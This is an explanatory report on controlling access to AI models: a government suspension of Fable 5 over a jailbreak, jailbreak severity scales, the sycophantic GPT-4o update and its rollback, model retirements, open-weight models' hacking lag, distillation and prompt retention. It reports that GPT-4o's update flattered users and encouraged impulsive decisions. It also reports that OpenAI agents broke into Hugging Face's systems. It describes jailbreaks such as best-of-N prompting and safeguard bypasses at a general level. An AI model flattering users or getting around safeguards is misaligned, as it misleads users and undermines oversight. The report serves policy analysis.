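In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the first night, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that it knew of no harmful result. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything, because nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a process set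 out in law and based on technical facts.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, could repeat the exploit demonstration and identify the same flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

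This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the same bypass might have released. It is easier to test whether a model can find a known flaw than to find out what a skilled attacker could achieve against unfamiliar software. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed a more relevant experiment, in which some people would try to exploit software with a jailbroken Fable 5, without knowing in advance where the flaws were, while others tried with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If the first group got no further than the others, the bypass gave no real advantage.

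The legal basis was also in doubt. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes two novel steps by the department, which treated an AI model as controlled technology and access through an API as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that at least some legislators thought the power didn't yet exist. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

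### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, the public model, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the worry is about who is using the model. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence terms again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

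The government withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1, nearly 19 days after the suspension. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited a little longer. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier against the reported technique. Anthropic says that when the technique still gets through, the answer may lack the detail an attacker would need. The company has not published how much false positives increased.

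It is hard to say how much the classifier influenced the decision. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. But Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, rapid notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Any of these may have mattered as much as the classifier.

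The suspension disrupted people outside the dispute. Businesses had to find every tool that sent requests to the two models, including software that automatically adopts the newest model. They could switch to Opus 4.8, but Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check first whether their contracts, data rules or testing procedures required a review. The order also shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Users who switched to Opus 4.8 got a less capable model with a narrower safety margin.

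### When withdrawal is proportionate

The June suspension is strong evidence that a provider can withdraw a model within hours, but it is much harder to establish whether the suspension made anyone safer. A withdrawal prevents only the harm that attackers could do with the model but not with the next best tool. If Anthropic's tests were complete, the suspension prevented almost no harm. It may have prevented serious harm if the bypass could have released more than Amazon's report demonstrated, but nobody will be able to measure how much.

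Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks is an attempt to settle such arguments in advance, using four criteria.

| Criterion | What reviewers ask | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Available tools can do as much | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | For how many kinds of attack does it work? | A single flaw | Many targets or types of attack |
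| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale treats skill at hacking separately from skill at handling AI models. For example, a jailbreak might be trivial to carry out but help only novice hackers, or take weeks of clever prompting but help experts a great deal.

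The Fable 5 dispute is almost entirely about capability gain. Anthropic's evidence puts the gain at zero, which would make the whole rating zero. But if officials were right and the gain was large, one of Anthropic's own arguments would count against the company. According to Axios, it had told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple. That is reassuring if the technique yields only what other models provide freely, but if it yields something new, its simplicity increases the risk because more people can use it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests that several companies had independently found ways to jailbreak the model. If so, discoverability would also raise the score.

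CNAS proposes four similar criteria but adds "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or long tasks that the model carries out on its own. This seems worth including, because a technique that produces one forbidden paragraph is less useful to a hacker than one that keeps working through hours of automated work.

Anthropic's scale rates the severity of jailbreaks but doesn't set a level at which a provider should withdraw a model. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, the company promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. CNAS comes closer to a rule, setting out responses that escalate with the risk: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with verified identities, and cutting off the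 public. In June the government began near the most restrictive end of this range and then moved to less restrictive measures.

A comparison with GPT-5.5 shows why the rating has to depend on the model as well as the jailbreak. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. That is much broader than anything Anthropic acknowledged for Fable 5, yet GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June. The government's position is consistent if Mythos-level hacking ability is as far ahead as Anthropic itself had said, because even a narrow jailbreak of a much stronger model could be more useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak of a weaker one.

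There is also a case for suspending first and testing afterwards. Let *p* be the probability that a jailbreak gives attackers a real new ability, *H* the harm that one day offline would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of that day to everyone else. Another day of suspension is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

If *H* is 100 times *C*, even a *p* of 2% justifies the first day of suspension. But officials should update *p* as test results come in. If weaker models keep matching the supposed breakthrough, *p* may soon fall below 1%, and the suspension is then no longer worthwhile. On this reasoning, officials could have been right to want Fable 5 offline on June 12 and still have kept it offline far too long. The estimate of *H* also depends on whether a narrower measure is available. If a new classifier can stop nearly all the harm within a day, suspending the model for a month adds little.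 Anthropic's scale reflects this by letting reviewers raise a rating when there is no quick fix.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

Most changes to a model are unrelated to hacking or export law. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an ordinary update to GPT-4o that went wrong. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year.

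The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the high-scoring ones. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

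OpenAI's usual tests did not detect the new version's sycophancy before release. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the version based on the favourable results. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

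OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt late that night and started a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults, so the update was fully reversed about five days after its first release.

This is a clearer success for controlled access than the Fable 5 suspension. Nobody seriously disputed the fault, an older version was ready to replace the new one, and users lost almost nothing they wanted. If OpenAI had distributed the update as a download, many copies would probably still be in use. But OpenAI could also give the faulty version to all of ChatGPT's users within two days, and it hadn't announced the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. The rollback could not undo any decisions users had made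 on the model's advice over the weekend.

### Retiring GPT-4o

GPT-4o itself stayed in ChatGPT for less than another year. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 when GPT-5 came out, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Chief executive Sam Altman promised ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, announcing the retirement on January 29, 2026 and carrying it out on February 13. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

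OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Of the 500 million weekly users the previous spring, 0.1% would be half a million people. The figure also understates demand if it includes free users, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some of those people had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing style. Their loss is a drawback of controlled access, since nobody could have taken a downloaded model away from them. It is less clear that OpenAI should have kept the model running for them. The warmth they valued was closely related to the agreeableness that OpenAI had found harmful in its extreme form, and the company had listed emotional over-reliance among its concerns. Longer notice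 would have been kinder in either case. OpenAI moved old conversations to newer models by default, so a user could return to a familiar chat and find a model with a different personality continuing it.

### What developers and researchers lose

Developers who build products on a model have more protection than ChatGPT users, because they can choose a dated version that stays the same until it is retired. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it. Microsoft, which offers models through its Azure cloud service, closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch and schedules its retirement for 18 months after launch, but reserves the right to retire it sooner in an emergency.

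OpenAI has not always met its own standard. The comparison below uses shutdown dates from its current list and an earlier copy, OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Each version's lifetime starts on the date in its name.

| Version | Notice given | Shutdown | Length of notice | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 6 months | 29 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months | 29 months |
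| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months | 20 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 6 months | 17 months |

OpenAI gave users of the second GPT-4o version and GPT-4.1 half the promised notice, and its list gives no safety or compliance reason. Model lifetimes are also getting shorter. A company that moved from GPT-4.5 to GPT-4.1 in July 2025, as OpenAI recommended, has to move again 18 months later.

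Each move takes work because a developer has usually adjusted the instructions, the checks on the output and the surrounding software to suit one model. Even a better model can break the product, for example by formatting its answers differently. OpenAI advises running typical requests on both models and comparing the answers, speed and cost before switching. A small firm with one app can do this in an afternoon, but a hospital or bank that must formally validate its software may need more than six months.

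Customers who have fine-tuned a model are worse off, because their versions disappear with the underlying model. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and existing customers cannot start new training there after January 6, 2027. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down eight days later, and by then their owners cannot use the platform to retrain on a newer model.

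When a company retires a model, researchers outside the company can no longer repeat experiments on it. OpenAI has removed the standard versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from its API, along with its early reasoning model o1. Other scientists can still examine the prompts and answers saved from a study, and can try the same prompts on a newer model. But if the result differs, they cannot tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new model behaves differently. A study that takes a year to run and another year to publish may describe a model that its readers can no longer use.

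Providers normally keep a model's weights after retiring it, so this loss is partly their choice. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but probably few academic groups could afford it. A researcher who needs others to be able to repeat the work in five years has good reason to use an open-weight model instead, even a weaker one.

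## What control is worth when similar models can be downloaded

A hacker whom a provider has banned can switch to an open-weight model, just as a researcher can, and loses little if that model is as good. Monitoring and withdrawal therefore protect people only while the closed model can do something that no unmonitored model can.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of this argument about propaganda. It listed what a propagandist needs in order to use AI: a model that writes realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to spread the text, and an audience that believes it. A provider's rules can cut off access. But the paper noted that if many organisations built large models, propagandists would be more likely to get hold of one, legitimately or by theft, and that they might also fine-tune a smaller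 model for their own purposes.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, defined as the misuse they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology, such as web search. An analyst first specifies the threat, then works out how much of it exists without open-weight models and how well existing defences cope. Next, the analyst estimates what releasing the weights would add and how hard that would be to defend against, stating the uncertainties and assumptions.

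Kapoor and colleagues asked how much harm a release adds to what is already possible, and the same comparison can be used to estimate how much harm restricting a model prevents. Keeping a model closed prevents almost no harm from routine phishing emails, because many downloadable models can write them. Anthropic relied on a similar comparison in the dispute over Fable 5, where its main defence was that weaker models could match the reported behaviour.

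The value of controlling access can change quickly. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found only weak evidence of marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, and cited automated searches for software flaws as a case where that risk was low. They also expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. Two years later, hacking was the US government's reason for acting against Fable 5.

### A formula for the value of delay

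Suppose misusers make *a* attempts a month to use a closed model, and the provider stops a share *d* of them. At first, each successful attempt would do *u* more harm than the same attempt with the best unmonitored model. As open-weight models catch up, this extra harm falls evenly to zero over *T* months, so it averages *u*/2. The harm averted is then

*a* × *d* × *u* × *T* / 2.

As an invented example, if *a* = 20, *d* = 0.6, *u* = 1 and *T* = 6, the provider averts 36 units of harm. If open-weight models catch up in three months instead of six, it averts 18. Raising the share stopped from 60% to 90% would avert as much harm as lengthening the lead from six months to nine.

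The extra harm may not fall evenly, because open-weight models might gain the ability to take over a browser suddenly. If the extra harm stays at 1 for the full six months and then drops to zero, the provider averts 72 units. If open-weight models instead acquire most of the ability early, the total could be well below 36.

Some misusers will move to a weaker open-weight model before it matches the closed one, because nobody is monitoring its use. That leaves fewer attempts for the provider to stop. Others will stay with the closed model out of convenience, so the extra harm may never quite reach zero. For any real provider, *d* is a guess, since nobody knows how much misuse goes unnoticed.

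The formula's biggest omission is what defenders do with the delay. Suppose that after six months attackers make 20 attempts a month with open-weight models, but repairs made during the delay reduce the harm of each attempt by 0.1 units for the next two years. The repairs would avert 20 × 0.1 × 24 = 48 units of harm, more than the monitoring did.

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Defenders in Project Glasswing used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had similarly strong abilities.

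Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported an experiment with Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to distribute fixes quickly as well as find flaws early.

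### How far behind open-weight models are

To measure the lag, researchers take an open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with a general index of ability. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, scored 51 in June 2026, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by then Fable 5 had already scored 60. Open-weight models therefore took 3.4 months to reach an older level, while *T* in the formula is the time they will take to reach the current one.

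Epoch AI, a research group, tracks how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, both overall and in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first hacking comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its American counterpart, CAISI, covered both the overall lag and the lag in hacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result for a model from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek.

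| Ability | Measured by | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models | About 3 |
| Overall | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 |
| Overall | CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Overall | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Hacking | UK AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
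| Hacking | UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

This disagreement matters because, in the invented example, a four-month lead averts 24 units of harm and an eight-month lead averts 48. UK AISI's figures suggest that the hacking lag has shrunk since 2025, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of UK AISI's 2026 range, so it's unclear whether the lag is still shrinking.

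The evidence on biology is much more limited. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results show that GLM-5.2 is less guarded but don't measure how many months it lags in the ability to help someone make a weapon. UK AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

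### Why a benchmark lag can mislead

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks. Developers can train a model on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score more than its ability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on a public programming test (75% to 87%) and by 19 points on a private one (42% to 61%).

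A model can also earn a respectable score without being able to complete an attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. One test, ExploitBench, gives credit for each stage of turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser into an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% but did not reach the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The leading closed models, tested with their outer safeguards switched off, reached it for 20 flaws on average.

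Average scores can also understate the danger. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, and a criminal can try again. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. Real networks are harder targets because, unlike the simulation, many have defenders who would notice the failed attempts.

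The lower price of open-weight models makes repeated attempts more practical. UK AISI put the cost of a full-length run on this network at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so their lag may be somewhat shorter than it measured.

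Which model ranks higher can depend on the test. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at finding flaws and investigating attacks in two private evaluations, whereas CAISI placed it clearly behind them. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at building exploits.

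Sources similarly disagree over whether open-weight models have caught up with Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. But on Epoch AI's wider hacking index, GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. For an attacker who mainly needs exploits, Blanco's result is probably more relevant.

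### Copying a model through its own API

Selling access to a model also lets competitors catch up through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. Answers that set out the reasoning step by step are especially useful. The stronger model can also write practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, so the dispute is only about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

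In 2025, White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to China-US Focus. More detailed allegations came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

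In June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. The roughly 25,000 accounts averaged only about 26 exchanges a day each, no more than a busy programmer might send. A provider therefore has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together, and Anthropic looks for repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The companies use resellers that spread traffic over many accounts and replace each banned account with a new one. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

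Bans can't stop every way of collecting a model's answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that companies can also buy other people's saved conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than collecting answers directly.

In July 2026, the US government also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, while defending legitimate distillation and open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September, the FBI and two other agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also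 accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation later that month.

ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory. Alibaba had also not immediately answered Reuters in June. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry also rejected the claim and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

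If Anthropic's figures are right, somebody collected its models' answers on an enormous scale, but the figures don't show how many months the copying saved. Anthropic has not published a measurement to support its claim that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and it uses the allegation to argue for the chip export controls it already supported. EconoTimes notes that the later disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector either.

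The dates also limit how much copying Fable 5 could have contributed to Kimi K3. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days in total, before and after its suspension. Any answers collected through ordinary access could therefore have been used only late in Kimi K3's development. Such late use is still possible, because distillers can move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

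Classifiers may slow the copying of dangerous abilities in particular. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 did better on general tests than on hacking because Anthropic's classifiers had blocked the most advanced hacking answers, leaving few for Moonshot to copy. If so, classifiers lengthen *T* as well as stopping individual misusers. This explanation is plausible but untested, and a developer can instead teach the ability directly, as Z.ai did when it trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

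In the invented example, if distillation shortened the lead from six months to four, the harm averted would fall from 36 units to 24. A provider can slow the copying by offering its strongest model to fewer people, but then fewer people benefit from it.

### Using the delay, and ending it

Even a short delay before similar models can be downloaded can be worth having. UK AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders, and a few months may be enough to repair widely used software. Some open-weight developers have also begun to see value in delay. In August 2026, Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners and held back the weights. An AI governance researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. But the weights were publicly available by early September, and Fasano and colleagues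 found that simple techniques then got past the model's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests.

The release of GLM-5.3 also offers a rough test of how much harm the delay had been preventing. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is some evidence that *u* was smaller than Anthropic feared, but it is not strong, because people who run a model on their own computers leave no provider logs to investigate, and victims may take months to discover a break-in.

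Defenders can use downloaded models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since a technology company can adopt a new model much faster than a hospital.

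Better open-weight models do not in themselves reduce the burden that controls place on legitimate users. Suppose that, in the invented example, false positives and other burdens do 3 units of harm to users each month. Monitoring averts 12 units a month at first, so it is clearly worthwhile. After four and a half months it averts only 3, and from then on the controls do more harm than they prevent. If the provider keeps them in place for a full year, the harm to users totals 36 units, which equals all the harm that monitoring averted.

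Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 partly account for the availability of similar models. A search for software flaws should no longer count as high-risk once other widely available models can find the same flaws. But Anthropic would still block many of these requests, and someone at the company has to notice when other models can find those flaws.

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes that companies commit in advance to reviewing their decisions about model access, and state when they would grant or revoke it. The paper urges particular caution about releasing weights, because a company can loosen its controls later but cannot recall a download. That is a good reason to start with strict controls when nobody knows how long the company's lead will last, but a much weaker reason to keep them once a comparable model is available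 to anyone.

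## Who can read the prompts

Monitoring requires a record of what users asked. The provider's investigators may read it, but a court, the police, a hacker or the buyer of a bankrupt company can also obtain it.

### What a prompt can reveal

People paste a whole medical report into a chatbot and ask what it means. They ask whether a message they sent counts as harassment, or what to say to the police. At work they attach source code, sometimes containing passwords, and drafts of contracts or product plans that would be useful to a competitor. The provider can usually connect these prompts to an account, a payment card and an internet address. Even without those, a few months of chats may identify someone who mentions an employer, a diagnosis and a child's school.

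AI agents send the provider material that the user never chose to send. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) notes that an agent working through Slack messages, browsers and internal files can encounter far more information than a chatbot handling one customer-service transcript. The user may not know which files the agent opened, or therefore what the provider's log contains.

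### How long providers keep it

The terms depend more on the type of account than on the company. In the table, OpenAI's terms come from its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, last updated in October 2025. Anthropic's business terms come from its *Covered Models* and date from November 2026. Anthropic's consumer terms and all of Google's terms date from 2025.

| Account | How long the provider normally stores prompts | Use for training |
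|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Unless the user opts out |
| OpenAI, API | 30 days in its logs | Not by default |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Not at all | No |
| Anthropic, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Depends on the user's setting |
| Anthropic, business | At least 30 days for Fable and Mythos models; under the customer's own agreement for others | Only with explicit permission |
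| Anthropic, ZDR | Not at all on older models; on Fable models, only eligible customers can have ZDR, for a limited time | No |
| Google, consumer Gemini app | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen | Unless the user turns off saved activity |
| Google, paid Gemini API | 55 days, to detect abuse | No |
| Google, ZDR on its cloud | Not at all, once the customer turns off caching and obtains an exemption from abuse logging | No |

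All three companies make exceptions for legal duties and may keep material longer if it looks like misuse. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reports that Anthropic can keep a flagged exchange for up to two years. Anthropic's classifiers flag a good deal of harmless security and biology work, so some of the prompts it keeps longest will come from people who did nothing wrong.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

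When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it began requiring every prompt and answer on these models to be stored for 30 days, whichever platform the customer used. Nothing changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the change affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). They could keep ZDR for older models but had to turn storage on wherever they wanted to use the new ones. Customers that had negotiated ZDR lost it for all traffic to the new models and could not opt out, according to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) by the research firm Forrester.

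Anthropic wanted the stored prompts to detect attacks spread over many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. Thirty days of stored prompts would cover the three weeks in which attackers used one stolen API key, but only the end of the Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns, unless the provider had flagged and kept earlier prompts.

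Anthropic also said in June that its employees could open a conversation only if its systems had flagged potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use tools that prevented copying and downloading, and a tamper-proof log would record every time they viewed a conversation.

Anthropic has since reworded this in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The reviewers and the log remain, but the threshold is now "potential harm" without "serious", and a flag is only one example of what can lead to a review. The sentence about preventing copies is gone. The exception to deletion after 30 days used to apply to data in a safety investigation. It now applies to anything the automated systems have flagged, but Anthropic's list of covered models still mentions an investigation. A customer who relied on the June wording now has a weaker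 assurance and had no say in the change, though perhaps nothing has changed in practice.

Under Anthropic's June terms, prompts were to stay in Amazon's or Google's cloud if the customer bought access there. This conflicts with InfoQ's report that month about Amazon Bedrock.

Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 within a day or so, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), which cites The Verge. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reports that Microsoft worried a rival could see customer data or company secrets in a flagged prompt during an investigation. Microsoft was still offering the model to its customers, as Telecom Live's *Microsoft is not the only company ‘warning’ about using Anthropic Claude Fable* notes, and its subsidiary GitHub (2026) told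 users of its coding assistant that Fable 5, unlike the other Claude models there, required data retention.

Most companies don't compete with Anthropic, but many had other reasons to refuse. Willing reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives some of the reasons. A firm that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers and update their contracts. Tight rules limit who may see some material, such as privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, so the firm wants its own trained people to do any review.

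Anthropic gave way in less than three months, after talking to more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. It announced a system that leaves the logs with the customer, and offered eligible organisations zero data retention on Fable models until that system is ready. It still keeps everyone else's data for at least 30 days. Anthropic says it never wanted the data for training and has never trained on business data without explicit permission. That seems unlikely to have reassured Microsoft, which was worried about who might read the data in an investigation.

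### What a court can demand

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other publishers joined later. Some of the evidence they wanted was in users' chats.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). Users who deleted a chat could therefore no longer rely on OpenAI to erase it within 30 days. The order did not cover large organisations on ChatGPT Enterprise or universities on ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers either, because it had nothing stored to preserve.

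OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations* (2025). But OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving chats from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had listed. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the saved data.

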